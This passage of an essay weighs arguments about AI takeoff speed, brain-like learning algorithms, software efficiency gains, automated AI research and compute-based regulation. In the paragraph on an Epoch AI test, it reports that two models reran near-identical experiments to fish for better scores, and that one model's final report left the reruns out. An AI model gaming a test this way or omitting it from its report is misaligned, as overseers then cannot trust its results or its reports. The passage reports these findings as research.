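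Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation. A brain-like program might do better if it learned from trillions of words, even though people don't. Developers could use the combination long before the new method was good enough alone, so the program would pass through human ability more gradually.

Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. In his thought experiment, a module makes Alice repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. She would learn less this way than by asking Bob what he meant, as she normally would. Predicting Bob would help her, but that is different from copying him. Greenblatt replied that the label doesn't matter as long as human data helps the program improve. Current models support his view to some extent, since developers already combine imitation with reinforcement learning, but nobody can test whether that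 would work with a method that hasn't been invented.

Part of the disagreement comes from Byrnes counting the 0 to 30 person-years from the point at which the new method does impressive things that language models can't. As language models improve, the new method has to do more to reach that point. A new program that could only write competent code would once have been astonishing, but would now attract little attention. This makes a short interval more plausible, but it also means that the world might already have very capable AI, and perhaps better defences, when the interval begins.

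### What Go suggests about the distance

Greenblatt used the game of Go to estimate how much more computation an AI might need to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above the median, which is 3 above the best person. AlphaZero gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. Greenblatt therefore estimates that the improvement would take 30 to 300 times more computation.

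The calculation is

extra computation = 10^(5.5/g)

where 5.5 is the distance in standard deviations and g is the gain per tenfold increase. With g at 4 the factor is 24, and with g at 2 it is about 560, so Greenblatt's range is a rounded one. For general AI near the level of the best people, he expects a g of only 1.2. If that applied to the whole distance, the factor would be about 38,000.

Byrnes can point to a faster case, AlphaGo Zero, a close predecessor of AlphaZero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the strength of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above that of the best. Greenblatt thinks such training curves overstate the speed of progress, because a developer who wanted only the weaker player would have trained a smaller network with less compute. He adds that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range.

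Going from a skilled program to a strongly superhuman one by using 300 times as much hardware could take weeks or years, depending on how efficient the first skilled program is. If one gaming card can train the skilled program, then 300 cards can train the superhuman one, and a small company could buy them within weeks. If the skilled program needs 100,000 data-centre chips, the superhuman one needs 30 million, far more than any single data centre holds.

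### How quickly software could become more efficient

Better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed. Greenblatt imagines an early program that needs a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime, and he expects researchers to take some time to remove this disadvantage. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction, or ten halvings, would take nearly seven years. If AI made research ten times faster, the same reduction would take about eight months. Greenblatt's forecast for takeoff is roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

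Byrnes replies that once researchers understood the brain in outline, they could quickly use some 100,000 neuroscience papers to fill in the details. He asks what could hold progress back for hundreds of person-years without also preventing the first impressive results. Greenblatt answers that inefficiency could, because a program could be impressive on a giant cluster but far too expensive to run in large numbers.

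Past progress may also have depended on large computers. Earlier work had estimated that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce these gains, but their small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold improvement. Most of the improvement they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computation. This is a problem for the idea that a researcher with a few GPUs could find and perfect a new method alone, because a better algorithm might look ordinary until somebody ran it at scale. Brain-like learning could be an exception, but its supporters would have to show that its advantage appears in small systems.

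In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use human learning as a yardstick to estimate how far these gains could go. Brains show that AI software can learn at least as efficiently as a person does over a lifetime, and evolution probably didn't reach the limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate that efficiency could still improve by roughly 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has fully automated AI research. They give about a 60 percent chance that this automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

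The brain is better evidence for the lower end of that range than for the upper end. It shows that learning at its efficiency is possible with a known power supply, but gains beyond it have no such precedent. The comparison is also imprecise, because estimates of the brain's computation differ by several orders of magnitude. Even if large gains are possible, they may not come quickly, since each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

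### Automating work with today's methods

Patel doubts that AI needs human-like learning to have a large economic effect. Much office work consists of common tasks, and a company can prepare a model for those in advance, even if the training is inefficient. Patel expects people to keep the work that regularly brings unfamiliar problems, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

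*The data black hole at the center of AI* says that AI companies plan to handle the remaining jobs by automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This would be a different route to a fast takeoff. AI systems with poor sample efficiency would use companies' existing data centres to invent a more sample-efficient system, so the new method could require a lot of compute at first.

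Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an early test of whether this could work. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new way to train a model after pretraining, without internet access. Epoch judged the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it. A method of this kind gets more learning out of each attempt, so the test is close to the research that Patel describes.

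Neither model found a method comparable to SDPO. Sol's best method reached 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, the gain that counted was 15 percent, and it seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's final report didn't mention the reruns.

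Newer models whose training data probably included SDPO still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when given the text of the paper. Having the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty. Still, this was a single problem with few attempts, and Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast.

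*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies with a similar result. The agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers judged the results inadequate.

But research aids can speed up a field long before they can replace its researchers. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) argues that AI has already automated a major part of AI research by writing and testing code. It cites METR's estimates of the length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling every four or five months on average.

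The kind of improvement matters as well as its speed. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts two examples. An AI system made a piece of graphics-card code for the protein-folding program AlphaFold more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions, using a similar strategy but executing it better. In 2024, people developed Muon, a method of updating a network's parameters that cut the training time of a small language model by 21 percent. The percentages are similar, but Muon came from original research and can be used to train many other networks. Finding a brain-like learning algorithm would presumably take more ideas like Muon.

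Models may also become better learners without a single breakthrough. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models were the first to improve substantially over ten plays of the board game Earthborne Rangers. If ordinary development continues to narrow the gap, human-like learning may arrive gradually. Ten plays take far less time than the months or years over which people develop a skill, and Byrnes expects language models to fail over such long periods. He predicts that a model trained on its own conclusions would eventually make its mistakes permanent and build further mistakes on them. One reader replied that this might not happen if the model checked its conclusions with experiments and human review before training on them.

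### What each view implies for controlling hardware

Governments can regulate AI through hardware because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which are hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

If Byrnes is right, such rules will not cover the most dangerous system. He puts the training of human-level AI at 2 × 10^22 operations, one five-hundredth of the European threshold. He expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to train superintelligence once the method is known, and considers even ten H100s nearly impossible to track. He also doubts that governments could stop researchers from publishing small experiments that lead to the method. He thinks monitoring large data centres would help only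 slightly, and wants people to work out how to make brain-like AI safe before anyone can build it.

Byrnes also worries that campaigns against large language models could backfire. Researchers developing alternatives can present their work as safer, though he thinks it is more dangerous.

Knoche concludes that compute governance will probably remain relevant because training will stay far beyond consumer hardware. But his minimum, a thousand times the best consumer card, doesn't guarantee that it will remain relevant. A thousand cards at $2,500 each cost $2.5 million, which many companies could afford. Running for a year at 2 × 10^14 operations per second each, they would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. Hardware controls would work much better if the learner also needed as many parameters as a brain, because standard training would then require the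 memory of 50,000 such cards.

On Greenblatt's account, the first versions would need large clusters, so governments would have some time to see who was building them and intervene. Better algorithms would gradually reduce the hardware a developer needed. A fixed threshold would therefore lose its value, and governments would have to lower it repeatedly or use the time to prepare other safeguards.

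If, as Patel thinks, better data drives most progress, a competitor can gain much of that progress by asking a leading model questions and training on the answers. He thinks this is why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A country that restricted chip sales but let anyone use its best models would still be giving away part of those models' ability.

Bouchard's conclusion would make controls aimed at human-level AI less urgent, but it gives no reason to trust today's thresholds in the long run, because nobody knows how much hardware an undiscovered method will need. It is also easier to control training than use. Knoche thinks a finished human-level model might fit on a consumer graphics card even if training it took a data centre, though he doubts it could improve itself much on the same card. If someone published or stole such a model, restrictions on large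 clusters could slow the development of its successors but couldn't stop people from running it.
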